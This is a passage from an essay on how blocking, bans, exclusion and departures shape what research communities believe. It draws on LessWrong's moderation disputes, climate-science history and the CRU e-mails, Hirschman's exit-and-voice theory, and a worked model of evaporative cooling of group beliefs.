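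The null result on Facebook is harder to apply to small research communities. Voters in 2020 could hear about the election from television, friends and newspapers, so changing their Facebook feed removed little they couldn't get elsewhere. A researcher in a specialty of 20 people might have only one colleague who has tried a certain method. If she blocks him, she may not hear for months that it failed. But researchers also have papers, conferences and email, and an online block may matter little to two people who referee each other's work.

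The outcomes also differ. The experiments mostly measured attitudes, while the question for a research community is whether people become more accurate. The measure closest to accuracy was belief in false claims, but a false election rumour is not much like a disputed result that specialists are still testing.

Researchers have also left a platform together. In *Why Academics Are Leaving Twitter for Bluesky* (2025), Quelle and colleagues tracked about 300,000 academics from 2023 to early 2025 and found that 18% had moved to Bluesky, a rival network. Rates differed by discipline and political expression, but not by conventional measures of academic standing. Academics responded more when people they followed left than when their own followers did. Those who rebuilt more of their old network on Bluesky stayed more active there.

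Moving to another platform can cut more ties than blocking someone. An academic who quits Twitter loses her ties there with everyone who stays, including people she would have liked to keep in touch with. Politics influenced who left, so each platform may also have ended up with a narrower range of political opinion. That need not narrow the range of scientific ideas unless the camps in a field divide along political lines.

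### Why researchers block people

Ending very unpleasant contact can protect discussion. In 2015, Bastian received a wave of abuse while a post of hers circulated during a dispute about sexism in science. She felt as if she had blocked or muted hundreds of accounts, though the number was under 200. She wrote that aggression in the dispute had intimidated people on one side into silence. Harassment can therefore remove more people from a discussion than blocking the harassers would.

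Bastian at first doubted that blocking worked, because harassers could see that she had blocked them and treated the block as a trophy. By 2021 she had changed her mind and was blocking people and rarely muting them, because muting seemed to let abuse and misinformation spread more widely.

Limited attention is a reason to block even polite people. The users in Sasahara and colleagues' model see only ten messages at a time. If one prolific person writes four of them, only six are left for everybody else. A researcher who stops reading that person gets more variety if the replacements differ from each other. Blocking can make sense even when the person is right, as long as whoever would take the space is more useful.

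One hostile person can drive several good contributors away. A forum that refuses to ban anyone will still lose people, but they will be the ones who least enjoy a fight. Moderators then have to weigh the critic they can see against an unknown number of authors who may never have started posting.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, a moderator banned a user for six months for trolling. The user had mostly posted against what they saw as the community's groupthink. In *Moderator Comments*, the moderator admits to being slightly worried about making the forum more like an echo chamber.

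### Author bans on LessWrong

LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI that many AI safety researchers use. In 2018 its moderators announced in *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* that authors could delete comments on their own posts and ban people from commenting there. Authors needed 100 karma (points earned from votes) to do this on personal blog posts and 2,000 on front-page posts. The lower threshold is now 50. The moderators wanted authors to feel safe posting, and hoped that different styles of discussion would compete within one site.

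One commenter suggested that the real purpose of letting authors moderate comments on their own posts was to attract Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, who wanted that power. Oliver Habryka, the head moderator, agreed that Yudkowsky's wish to delete comments had been a big consideration, but said he had planned the change before he and Yudkowsky discussed it.

Wei Dai, a long-standing member, argued against the rule in 2025 on the grounds that authors must judge their critics when they are most likely to be biased, and may be tempted to silence the most effective ones. Such a ban can also discourage other critics. The moderators' main reply was that a banned critic can still write a separate post, which may get more attention than a comment deep in a thread. But people who read only the original post may never find the critic's post.

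Several proposals would reduce this cost to readers. One would put a banned person's comments in a collapsed section under the post, and another would display critical posts above the comments. Said Achmiz, a frequent critic, proposed an "ignore" button that hides a person's comments only from the user who presses it. An alternative interface to the forum already had one. Other readers can still see the criticism, but an author who ignores the critic still appears to have no answer, which is much of what authors complain about.

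### The ban on Said Achmiz

In 2025 Habryka banned Achmiz from the whole forum for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) estimates that he had spent around 100 hours almost every year for seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented. He had weighed this against Achmiz's considerable help to the community, which included building the alternative interface and a website for the forum's founding essays.

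Habryka objects to a pattern in Achmiz's comments rather than to any single one. By his account, Achmiz would ask a question that implied the author had been careless. The author would answer, Achmiz would call the answer inadequate, and this would go on until the author gave up and perhaps stopped posting. Habryka guesses that a good reply takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment. At that rate, an hour of critical comments would take others about five hours to answer.

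He argues that authors could not easily ignore the questions, because onlookers would take silence to mean they had no answer. Few people vote on comments deep in a thread, so a handful of active users could also make an author think the whole forum agreed with the critic. A ban from the forum removes a person's votes as well as their comments.

The moderators had tried milder measures first. They had warned Achmiz, limited him to three comments per post per week for three months, and encouraged authors to ban him from their own posts. Achmiz then publicly criticised authors who banned him, and Habryka thought this put pressure on others not to use the tool.

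Habryka agrees that the ban has a downside. Many users told him that Achmiz kept LessWrong from becoming a place where people only praise each other. Another moderator, Raymond Arnold, had earlier valued Achmiz's resistance to fashionable ideas. A small community might miss that resistance most, because when its members share a fashionable mistake, few other people are there to notice it.

The strongest reply came from Achmiz's friend and collaborator Zack Davis. In *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026), he points out that people usually complain that critical comments on the forum are unrewarding or beside the point, not that they are false. He also thinks Habryka's examples leave out whether Achmiz was right. In one, the writer Benjamin Hoffman had claimed that his explanation of yeast would let readers make cider, and Achmiz cited instructions according to which simple methods give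 poor results. Habryka presents this as part of a pattern of insinuation, but Davis sees it as a relevant factual objection. Habryka had also praised a long comment by Achmiz in the same discussion.

Davis then checked the claim that Achmiz had discouraged good authors. Habryka had named five people, including himself, and referred to "dozens of others". One of the five, the blogger Scott Alexander, told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Alexander later added that he trusted Habryka's memory of a conversation they might have had around 2019. Another, Jacob Falkovich, had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had "flipped entirely to become positive" once he understood that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose.

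Other authors did object. Duncan Sabien had kept a post off the forum because of Achmiz, and Elizabeth van Nostrand, who was on Habryka's list, thought it would be good if Achmiz left. In a comment on *Three Missing Cakes or One Turbulent Critic*, Habryka guesses that Achmiz played some part in Hoffman's departure, and writes that he would choose Hoffman if he could keep only one of them.

Davis's check weakens the claim about dozens of authors, but testimony underrepresents both sides. People who quietly stop posting seldom explain why, and readers seldom tell the moderators when a sceptical question has saved them from a mistake. Habryka says he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors, because he had seen the effects himself. Davis answers that a commenter as harmful as Habryka describes ought to prompt such complaints, so a lack of them should count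 against Habryka's account.

Davis and Habryka's main practical disagreement is over whether author bans would have been enough. Eight users had banned Achmiz from their posts. Davis thinks this shows that the tool worked for people who wanted it, and two authors who disliked Achmiz's comments had said they preferred that kind of remedy to a ban from the forum. Habryka argues that the number could be low because banning Achmiz invited public criticism. But that criticism appeared on Achmiz's own page, and some of it explained why he could no longer reply to an author. If a forum lets authors exclude critics and also stops the critics from mentioning it, readers are even less likely to notice that criticism is missing.

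### How to tell whether a ban helped

Counting posts, comments or corrections after a ban would not settle the dispute. In a hypothetical forum, outside reviewers check every post from the year before and the year after a ban for serious errors.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 130 |
| Serious errors the reviewers found | 40 | 52 |
| Errors that commenters had already caught | 24 | 26 |
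| Errors that commenters had missed | 16 | 26 |

After the ban, the forum has more posts and more corrections, and its authors make errors at the same rate as before. But commenters catch half of the errors instead of 60%, so they miss ten more. Without the reviewers, nobody would know about the missed errors. Whether the forum has improved depends on how one weighs those ten additional missed errors against the 30 extra posts.

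Votes would be a poor substitute for reviewers because a ban changes who votes. The banned user no longer can, and people who dislike the ban may leave, so a post could score higher just because the voters are different. The reviewers should not know whether a post came before or after the ban.

Other things change from year to year, so the test needs a comparison group. The study of scientists' deaths used subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. On LessWrong, one could compare authors whose posts Achmiz often commented on before the ban with similar authors whose posts he rarely commented on. If Habryka is right, the first group should post more after the ban, relative to the second, and some authors who had left should return. If Davis is right, the first group should post about as much as before, and commenters should catch fewer errors in its posts. The comparison would miss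 people whom Achmiz had deterred from ever posting, and each group would need enough authors to distinguish a difference from chance.

A forum could get better evidence by testing a milder restriction before it bans anyone. For authors who agree to take part, the software could move a disputed critic's comments to a collapsed section on a random half of their posts. Reviewers could then compare the errors that commenters caught on each half, and the authors could report how willing they were to post again. This would measure the effect of the critic's comments fairly well, but not how many other critics stop criticizing after they see a full ban.

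## Climate science: neglected outsiders and excluded critics

It can take decades to find out whether a community was right to ignore someone. For half a century, most scientists wrongly dismissed the idea that burning coal could warm the planet. In 2003 and 2004, some climate scientists discussed boycotting a journal and keeping critics' work out of an official report. Those critics were wrong about most of what mattered, though not about everything.

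### Arrhenius and Ångström

In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, trying to explain the ice ages, calculated that halving the carbon dioxide in the air would cool Europe by 4 to 5°C, and that doubling it would warm the world by 5 to 6°C. His colleague Arvid Högbom had estimated that factories were already adding the gas about as fast as natural processes did. At that rate, Arrhenius thought, a doubling would take about 3,000 years. The historian Spencer Weart recounts this in the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026).

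A few years later another Swede, Knut Ångström, had his assistant, Herr Koch, send infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide. The gas absorbed about 10% of the radiation. When Koch removed a third of the gas, he reported that absorption fell by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Ångström concluded that carbon dioxide already blocked nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would make almost no difference. Water vapour also seemed to block exactly the same wavelengths when measured with the crude instruments of the time.

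Koch's measurement was off, since absorption should have fallen by about one point, but a better measurement would not have changed Ångström's mind. He mistakenly treated the atmosphere as a single slab, like the gas in the tube. Each layer of air absorbs radiation from below and emits some of its own, until the radiation reaches air thin enough for it to escape into space. Adding carbon dioxide raises the height from which it escapes. The air up there is colder and radiates less, so the planet loses less heat than it receives from the Sun and warms until the two balance again. Air cools by roughly 6.5°C per kilometre of height, so if the escape height rises by 150 metres, the surface warms by about 1°C, no matter how much of the radiation the air near the ground already blocks.

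Arrhenius replied in 1901 with a long paper that made the point about the upper layers and added that the air there is so dry that water vapour matters little. Other scientists seem not to have noticed the paper or not to have understood it. The few who had taken an interest in his theory had already turned to other questions, and for decades hardly anyone worked on it or measured carbon dioxide in the air.

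This case is closer to Zollman's model than the ulcer case was. The group was tiny, a single misleading result persuaded nearly everyone in it, and people then stopped collecting the evidence that could have corrected them. But Zollman's doctors give up because of bad luck, which more trials would correct. Here the mistake was in the reasoning, and somebody had to read Arrhenius's reply to find it, because repeating Koch's experiment would not have exposed it.

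In 1931 the American physicist E. O. Hulburt calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 4°C. He worked at a naval laboratory and published in the *Physical Review*, which few meteorologists read. Twenty years later, the American Meteorological Society's standard reference work still stated that scientists had abandoned the theory that carbon dioxide warms the climate, because water vapour already absorbed the same radiation.

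### How meteorologists received Callendar

Guy Callendar, an English expert on steam, took up meteorology in his spare time. *The Sky is Rising!*, a commentary on his paper *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), describes it as three papers in one. Callendar first estimated that people had added 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in 50 years and that three quarters of it was still there. He then calculated that this was warming the world by 0.003°C a year, and finally used weather-station records to show that temperatures had risen.

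Sir George Simpson, a leading meteorologist, called the link between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence". According to Nautilus, he also implied that a non-expert could not understand the atmosphere well enough to make calculations like Callendar's. But nobody blocked Callendar. The Royal Meteorological Society printed his paper in its journal, and climatology textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s routinely mentioned his work.

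Callendar's critics also had good reasons for doubt. His calculation left out the heat carried by rising air, and warmer air might produce more clouds, which would reflect sunlight. Old measurements of carbon dioxide were unreliable because the reading could depend on whether the wind came from a factory, a forest or a flock of sheep. Weart thinks that the scientists who brushed Callendar aside "were reasoning well enough". Later work supported Callendar on the rise in temperature and the effect of carbon dioxide, but his critics were right that most of the warming before 1940 was natural.

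James Fleming's biography, *The Callendar Effect*, credits Callendar with establishing the carbon dioxide theory. A reviewer quoted on the American Meteorological Society's page for the book would credit Arrhenius and his predecessors instead. The choice affects how long the delay seems, since it lasted about 60 years if the idea was ready in 1896 and about 20 if it was ready in 1938. In 1960, Callendar was still listing four reasons for the theory's "unpopularity" among some meteorologists. An account of this note, quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *November 19, 1960* (2023), adds that there was no organised opposition at the time.

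### Separation or poor data

Most of the changes in the 1950s came from outside meteorology. The American military paid for new measurements of infrared absorption, which mattered to weapons engineers. These showed that at low pressure the broad bands of carbon dioxide and water vapour break up into narrow lines with gaps between them, and that the most important lines of the two gases do not coincide. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass used a computer to model the atmosphere layer by layer, as a diversion from his weapons work. He calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 3 to 4°C.

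Many scientists still expected the oceans to absorb the extra carbon dioxide. In 1957 the oceanographer Roger Revelle realised that the chemistry of seawater lets the surface layer hold only about a tenth as much as a simple calculation suggests. He explained this so obscurely that Callendar, who cited his paper the next year, still wrote that he did not understand why the oceans were taking up so little. Two meteorologists in Sweden, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained it clearly in 1959. In 1960 Charles Keeling, using far more precise instruments than earlier researchers, reported that the level of carbon dioxide in the air was rising.

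| Objection to the theory | What answered it | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide already absorbs all it can | Reasoning about the upper air, which Arrhenius published in 1901 | Separation |
| Water vapour blocks the same radiation | Measurements at low pressure in the 1940s and 1950s | Poor data |
| The oceans will absorb the gas | Seawater chemistry known for decades, and measurements of radioactive carbon in the 1950s | Both |
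| Nobody has shown that the level is rising | Keeling's measurements, from the late 1950s | Poor data |

Better contact between specialties could have refuted the absorption argument decades earlier, and perhaps brought an earlier answer about the oceans. It could hardly have established the theory before the 1950s, because answering the other two objections required better instruments. But the data were poor partly because so few people thought the question worth a costly measurement. In Physics Today's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997), Weart attributes the breakthrough to an accidental meeting of old interests and new techniques. Callendar made that meeting more likely. According to Scientific American's *The Discovery of Global Warming [Excerpt]*, his claims prompted a few scientists to look again with the new techniques.

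### The dispute at *Climate Research*

By 2003 the carbon dioxide theory was the consensus, and the outsiders were people who doubted it. The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) explains that thermometer records cover only about the last 150 years, so researchers estimate earlier temperatures from "proxies" such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes used proxies to argue that the late twentieth century was the warmest period in the northern hemisphere for 1,000 years. People called their graph the "hockey stick" because it was fairly flat for centuries and then rose steeply.

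In January 2003, the astrophysicists Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas published a review of 240 earlier studies in the journal *Climate Research* and concluded that recent temperatures were not unusual. Their critics objected that they had mixed evidence about temperature with evidence about rainfall. For example, if one region was unusually dry in the year 1000 and another was unusually wet in 1200, that doesn't show that the hemisphere was ever warmer than it is now.

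The journal had ten editors who worked independently, and authors could send a paper to whichever they liked. Chris de Freitas, who had published sceptical views himself, handled this one. He sent it to four reviewers, none of whom recommended rejecting it. SourceWatch's *Climate Research (journal)* cites a count of 14 papers by sceptics that he had accepted since 1997, half of which had Pat Michaels as an author. SourceWatch campaigns on such issues, and the count does not show that the papers were bad. But because authors chose their editor, they could avoid those hostile to an unpopular idea and could also take a weak paper to a lenient one.

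Phil Jones of the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia heard about the paper in March. Before reading it, Jones (2003) told colleagues in an e-mail, "Best to ignore probably". He soon changed his mind and wrote that he would tell the journal he was having "nothing more to do with it" until it got rid of "this troublesome editor". Mann and 13 colleagues published a critique of the paper in *Eos*, the newspaper of the American Geophysical Union.

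The publisher, Otto Kinne, then made Hans von Storch editor-in-chief. Von Storch drafted an editorial about the failure of peer review, but Kinne would not let him print it unless all the other editors agreed. Clare Goodess, another editor, describes this in SGR's *Stormy Times for Climate Research*. Von Storch and several others resigned in protest. A press report reproduced by Climate Change Psychology (2011) gives the total as four resignations, while Gavin (2011) reports six in *Resignations, retractions and the process of science*. Kinne later conceded that the journal should have asked for revisions before publishing the paper. De Freitas reportedly called the affair a mixture of a witch-hunt and the Spanish Inquisition.

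### The e-mails and the inquiries

In November 2009 somebody released about 1,000 of CRU's e-mails without permission. In one from July 2004, Jones discussed a paper by the economist Ross McKitrick and Pat Michaels. They argued that economic development around weather stations had distorted the temperature record, and that correcting for this would cut the warming trend on land from 0.27°C to 0.11°C a decade. Jones was co-leading a chapter of the next report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments. He wrote that he and his co-leader would "keep them out somehow", even if they had to "redefine what the peer-review literature is".

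The university asked Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant, to investigate. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) found that two drafts of the chapter had left the paper out, and that the chapter's authors had rejected a reviewer's complaint about this. But the published version discussed the paper and gave reasons for disagreeing with it. Jones said that he had written the e-mail on the spur of the moment, and that the whole team had decided what to include. He also argued that if the paper were right, land temperatures would no longer fit those from the oceans and satellites.

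Russell and colleagues found no improper exclusion, though they allowed that the team may have rejected the paper too easily at first. Their evidence is stronger on what happened than on what Jones intended. The e-mail shows that he wanted to keep the paper out, and the published chapter shows that he either failed or changed his mind. One author could not decide alone whether to include the paper, because a large team wrote the chapter and separate editors checked how it answered every comment.

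Russell's report judged the scientists' reaction to *Climate Research* understandable and found no undue pressure on the journal. It concluded that the "rigour and honesty" of the CRU scientists were not in doubt, but it also found a "consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". CRU had been unhelpful and defensive when people asked which weather stations it used. Someone might have deleted e-mails to keep them from people making freedom-of-information requests. A graph that CRU supplied for a 1999 report was misleading because it did not make clear that a tree-ring series had been cut short and joined to other data. According to The Register (2010), Russell's report described the scientists as "united in defence against criticism".

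This was the third major British investigation of the affair (Associated Press, 2010), and critics did not trust any of them. In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for a group sceptical of climate policy, Montford argues that the investigations were hurried and not independent enough. He objects, for example, that the Royal Society let CRU suggest which of its papers another inquiry should examine. That is a reasonable complaint about a panel meant to judge CRU's science, but it has less force against Russell's main test, which anyone could repeat without having to trust the panel. His team downloaded weather-station data from the original sources and calculated the temperature trends themselves. The results hardly depended on which stations they chose.

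### Whether exclusion hid errors or protected standards

The critics argued that a closed group was protecting its mistakes, because anyone is unlikely to find errors when the same people build the reconstructions, review each other's papers and withhold data from outsiders. The scientists answered that a bad paper gains authority once published, and that politicians were already using this one. They thought the source would keep being wrong in the same direction, as do the doctors who discount a company's inflated figures in Holman and Bruner's model.

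The hockey stick is the best test of the critics' argument. McKitrick and Stephen McIntyre reported in 2003 that they could not reproduce it, and attributed its shape largely to errors and the choice of tree rings. Later work found that their procedure had dropped 77 of the 95 tree-ring series covering the years before 1500. Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann closely reproduced the hockey stick using the original data and method.

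But McIntyre and McKitrick were right about some things. They reported that the reconstruction failed one common check, which compares its ups and downs with thermometer readings left out of the calculation. An American government reviewer of the IPCC report pointed out that Wahl and Ammann's own tables confirmed this. The IPCC also accepted that their criticism of how Mann's team extracted the main patterns from tree rings might have some theoretical basis. Wahl and Ammann estimated its effect on the final curve at about 0.05°C.

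In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, reviewed the dispute. It had high confidence that the last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in 400 years, according to the National Academies' *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006). It had less confidence in reconstructions for the years 900 to 1600, so it was more cautious than Mann's team about the full 1,000 years. But the committee also wrote, in a passage of its report quoted by RealClimate (2006), that later reconstructions and other evidence had supported the team's basic conclusion.

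The IPCC's 2007 report showed 12 reconstructions that agreed, but many used the same tree rings. Keith Briffa, a CRU scientist who helped write the relevant chapter, had told a colleague in 2006 that "the real independence of the inputs to most subsequent analyses is minimal". As with the drug claims that Danchev and colleagues examined, agreement between studies that share materials is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies. The committee also had evidence from boreholes and retreating glaciers, which does not share the weaknesses of tree rings.

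It is an established fact that human emissions are warming the planet, and the evidence for it never depended on the hockey stick. Even if the Middle Ages had been as warm as today, the measured rise in carbon dioxide would still trap heat. Weart writes in his account for the American Institute of Physics that by 2000, computer calculations and evidence from ancient climates had together shown "unequivocally" that emissions were raising the temperature.

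The critics had found real faults, but no error large enough to overturn the main result. Their arguments still reached the IPCC and the National Research Council because the critics kept publishing elsewhere. The scientists were right that Soon and Baliunas's paper was weak, but the public critique in *Eos* did more to show this than a boycott could have. Secrecy about data was harder to defend. CRU's list of weather stations concealed no important error, so publishing it sooner would have done little harm and removed a reason for suspicion.

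Whether someone was an outsider was a poor guide to whether they were right. Simpson's remark about non-experts would have counted equally against Callendar and McIntyre. The specific objections to Callendar were more useful than that remark because later researchers could test them one by one.

### How displaced experts became opponents

Some opponents of climate science had once been near its centre. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed American scientists who doubted the consensus, both prominent campaigners and quieter sympathisers at mainstream institutions. In *Anatomy of Dissent* (2010), she attributes their doubts to their training, professional subgroup and past experiences, along with a few personal characteristics.

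The best-known campaigners were three physicists, Frederick Seitz, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow, who led the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. They had made their careers when nuclear physicists had the highest standing in science. From the 1970s, their influence and the funding for research they valued declined, while money went to environmental science and to climate models they considered inferior. Lahsen sees their campaign partly as a defence of their idea of science and their place in it. They also had strong political views and ties to business interests, so loss of status cannot fully explain the campaign.

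The meteorologists she interviewed were more moderate. Most accepted that the world had warmed and that people might be partly responsible, but they distrusted the computer models. *Anatomy of dissent* (Curry, 2013) quotes at length from Lahsen's later paper about them. Researchers who worked from observations saw modellers take over institutions such as the National Center for Atmospheric Research, and many lost some or all of their funding. A unit that their leaders had set up to detect climate change lost its authority to the IPCC after other scientists dismissed its members as bureaucrats and weather forecasters. One man joked that "nobody loves [them] anymore and nobody knows the real atmosphere". Curry, an atmospheric scientist and critic of the IPCC, recalls that by the mid-1990s the way to get a grant was to promise to improve climate models.

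Theoretical meteorologists also doubted the models, although they had lost much less. They tended to look down on modelling as a kind of engineering. In 1995, one of them identified with the school that considers the climate "an extraordinarily stable system", a view much like that of Callendar's critics. His case suggests that training can lead scientists to doubt the models even if they have lost no money or status.

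Surveys also show that doubt was more common in neighbouring professions. Weart cites a 2009 survey in which 97% of scientists who published mainly on climate agreed that human activity was significantly changing global temperature, compared with 47% of economic geologists. Many of those geologists worked for oil companies, so their interests may explain the gap better than displacement does. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Hot Air* reports another survey, in which 29% of the 121 television weather presenters who replied called global warming a scam. Lahsen did not study weather forecasters, and television presenters had not lost research grants to climate modelling.

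Her interviews therefore show how displacement can turn experts into opponents, but not how often it does. She mostly spoke to older scientists who already had doubts, and a fair test would also need displaced scientists who accepted the consensus. Some meteorologists may also have had doubts before they lost funding, since they told her that they were especially likely to lose it when their proposals were not designed to advance the theory of human-caused warming.

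Most of the meteorologists kept fairly quiet about their discomfort, and some made a point of rejecting the wider movement against climate science. But campaigners could offer an audience to people whose own field no longer seemed to want them, and Lahsen found that they recruited some of the meteorologists, a few of whom became full opponents. The modellers lost out too. By her account, good models needed people who understood the real atmosphere, and some modellers admitted that their colleagues were slow to recognise the models' faults. The people best able to point out those faults often felt that nobody was using what they knew.

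## Who leaves, and what happens to those who stay

Most of the meteorologists who doubted the climate models stayed in their field and said little in public. Other dissenters resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman explained that when an organisation's quality falls, the members who care most about quality often leave first. These members would also have complained most effectively, so their resignations can stop the organisation from recovering.

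One of Hirschman's examples is a state school whose teaching gets worse. The parents who mind most move their children to private schools. The head teacher sees pupils leaving but has no financial reason to change anything, and the parents who could have explained exactly what was wrong have gone. Hirschman thought such a school might do better with a monopoly, because those parents would have to stay and argue.

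The first person in a research group to notice that a method is failing is often the one who knows it best, and she can probably find another job. If she leaves without explaining why, the group's leaders learn that something is wrong but not what. A leading scientist's death has almost the opposite effect, because it removes a dominant figure and can make room for newcomers.

### Loyalty and the threat to leave

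Leaders take a complaint more seriously if the person making it might leave, but people are less likely to complain when they can easily leave. In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty keeps people in the organisation long enough to argue.

Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats exit and voice as a game between members and leaders. Leaving has drawbacks, and leaders can prevent it by changing their policy. Voice, which means having a say in that policy, has drawbacks too, but it gets members a share of the total gain from their staying. Suppose a researcher's departure would leave a laboratory 10 units worse off, and the smallest change that would keep her would leave it 4 units worse off. The laboratory gains 6 by making that change. She gets only the smallest change unless she has a say, in which case she can bargain for part of the 6. Some loyalty strengthens voice, but unconditional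 loyalty weakens it, because a researcher has nothing to bargain with if everyone knows she will never leave.

Employees also differ from parents at a school because a manager may treat a complaint as disloyal, so loyal staff may keep quiet. Leaders sometimes prefer their critics to leave. Hirschman observed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged opponents to go into exile, and called the right of asylum there almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". But he later acknowledged that exit can prompt voice. In East Germany in 1989, the growing exodus led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets.

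There is less evidence for the scheme as a whole than its fame suggests. *Exit, voice and loyalty*, by Dowding, John and colleagues, reviews three decades of work on it and calls the results "somewhat disappointing", partly because the scheme is more complex than it looks. *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, by Dowding and John, reports a survey about local public services. Dissatisfied people complained more, but dissatisfaction was only weakly linked to moving away. Moving house is a much bigger step than changing employer, so the link between dissatisfaction and leaving may be stronger among researchers.

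### Evaporative cooling

Hirschman was mainly concerned with whether an organisation can repair itself, but exits can also change what a group believes. Yudkowsky described this in 2007 in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, by analogy with a method physicists use to cool a cloud of trapped atoms. The fastest atoms escape from the trap, so the average energy of the rest falls. Similarly, if the most sceptical members of a group leave after a setback, the group's average conviction rises. A commenter on a later LessWrong post, *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example*, points out that the political theorist Russell Hardin had already proposed the mechanism under another name.

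Suppose nine researchers have credences of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 that their group's main approach will work. Anyone whose credence is more than 0.2 below the group's mean leaves.

| Credences in the group | Mean | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | The researchers at 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 | The researcher at 0.3 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.65 | The researcher at 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.7 | Nobody |

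The researcher at 0.3 was content to stay at first, but she left because other departures had moved the mean away from her. By the end, four people had left and the mean had risen from 0.5 to 0.7, although nobody had changed their mind or seen new evidence. An outsider who polled the group before and after might think the approach had started to work.

The more disagreement people tolerate, the less the mean moves. A member leaves when their credence is more than *t* below the mean. With evenly spaced credences, the mean is halfway between the lowest and the highest, so the lowest member leaves whenever the range is wider than 2*t*. With a highest credence of 0.9, the mean ends at about 0.9 − *t*. At a tolerance of 0.1, six people leave and the mean reaches 0.8, while at 0.4 everybody stays.

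This drift can bring the group closer to the truth by luck. But if the approach's true chance of working is 0.5, a forecast of 0.7 has a worse expected Brier score than a forecast of 0.5 (0.29 against 0.25).

If people more than 0.2 above the mean left too, the researchers at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 would leave together. The mean would stay at 0.5, but the range would shrink to 0.3–0.7. Anyone tracking only the average would miss the loss of the firmest doubters and of the enthusiasts most likely to keep testing the approach after a run of bad results.

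Talking first can prevent all of this. If each of the nine moves halfway towards the mean before anyone decides whether to leave, their credences run from 0.3 to 0.7 and everybody stays. Recruiting afterwards helps less. Suppose the five who remained hire two doubters, with credences of 0.3 and 0.4, and two believers, with credences of 0.6 and 0.7. The mean falls to 0.61, the two doubters are too far below it and leave, and the mean goes back up to 0.69.

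Yudkowsky concluded that a group should wait until well after expelling someone seems justified, because removing one outlier makes someone else the outlier. He also suggested that an articulate person who disagrees with everything makes milder dissent look reasonable, which is an argument for keeping a critic such as Achmiz. He acknowledged that this theory of moderation might not have worked very well for him in practice. He also saw some truth in the historian Thomas Kuhn's view that a science makes real progress only after its members stop trying to be understood by outsiders and take a shared body of technical work for granted.

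### Evidence for the idea

Yudkowsky's own evidence was anecdotal. On a mailing list he had been on, a small group insulted every libertarian until most of them quit, and the list's politics shifted to the left. When the novelist Ayn Rand's affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden became public, many of her followers left with Branden. The institute that carries on her work is reportedly more fanatical than her original circle.

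Yudkowsky also used *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the classic study of a group that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. One member walked out as soon as no saucer came, and the rest supposedly became more fervent. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, reports that the group's leader took back her prophecy, the group dissolved, and its attempts to win converts ended. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of Kelly's article, notes that this weakens Yudkowsky's case. He had used departures to explain why belief grew after the prophecy failed, but in this group it apparently did not grow.

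Formal models suggest that exits push a group to an extreme only if people leave mainly from one side. *When group level is different from the population level* (2010) adds groups to a bounded-confidence model. Anyone whose opinion is too far from their group's average, in either direction, moves to the group whose average suits them best, and there is always another group to join. The population reached full consensus at a lower level of tolerance than without groups, and large groups grew larger by taking in dissatisfied people from other groups. In a related model, *Opinion dynamics on a group structured adaptive network* (2009), intolerance of one's own group led to a few large, cohesive groups near the centre of opinion.

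Studies of real communities have to separate changes in who is present from changes in what those people think, which the case of the nine researchers keeps apart by design. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, could partly do this for two toxic communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted one and banned the other. One community supported Donald Trump, and the other was made up of "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. In the Trump community, the number of people posting fell from about 80,000 in the 120 days before the move to 38,500 in the 120 days after it, while posts per person rose from 37 to 69.

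Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 people by username across the two sites and found that they posted less after moving. Average activity per person still rose, because the people who moved had been unusually active all along. The Trump community's language became more hostile, with more talk of "we" and "they", while most changes in the incels' language could have been due to chance. A platform had pushed both communities out, so the comparison with a research group that loses its doubters is loose.

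A Swedish study comes closer, since it looks at the people who remain. In *Emigration and radical right populism*, Dancygier, Dehdari and colleagues followed elections in places that were losing population. For every 1% of its population that a municipality lost, the radical-right Sweden Democrats gained about half a percentage point, according to The Conversation's *Emigration the hidden catalyst behind the rise of the radical right*. Part of the gain came from who left, because the party's supporters were less likely than many other voters to move away. But the party also gained in precincts with steady populations inside shrinking municipalities, so some of the people who stayed had changed their minds. Dancygier and colleagues attribute this largely to closing schools and worsening services. These have no obvious counterpart in a research group, though a laboratory that loses its best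 people may also become a worse place to work.

### The split that produced Anthropic

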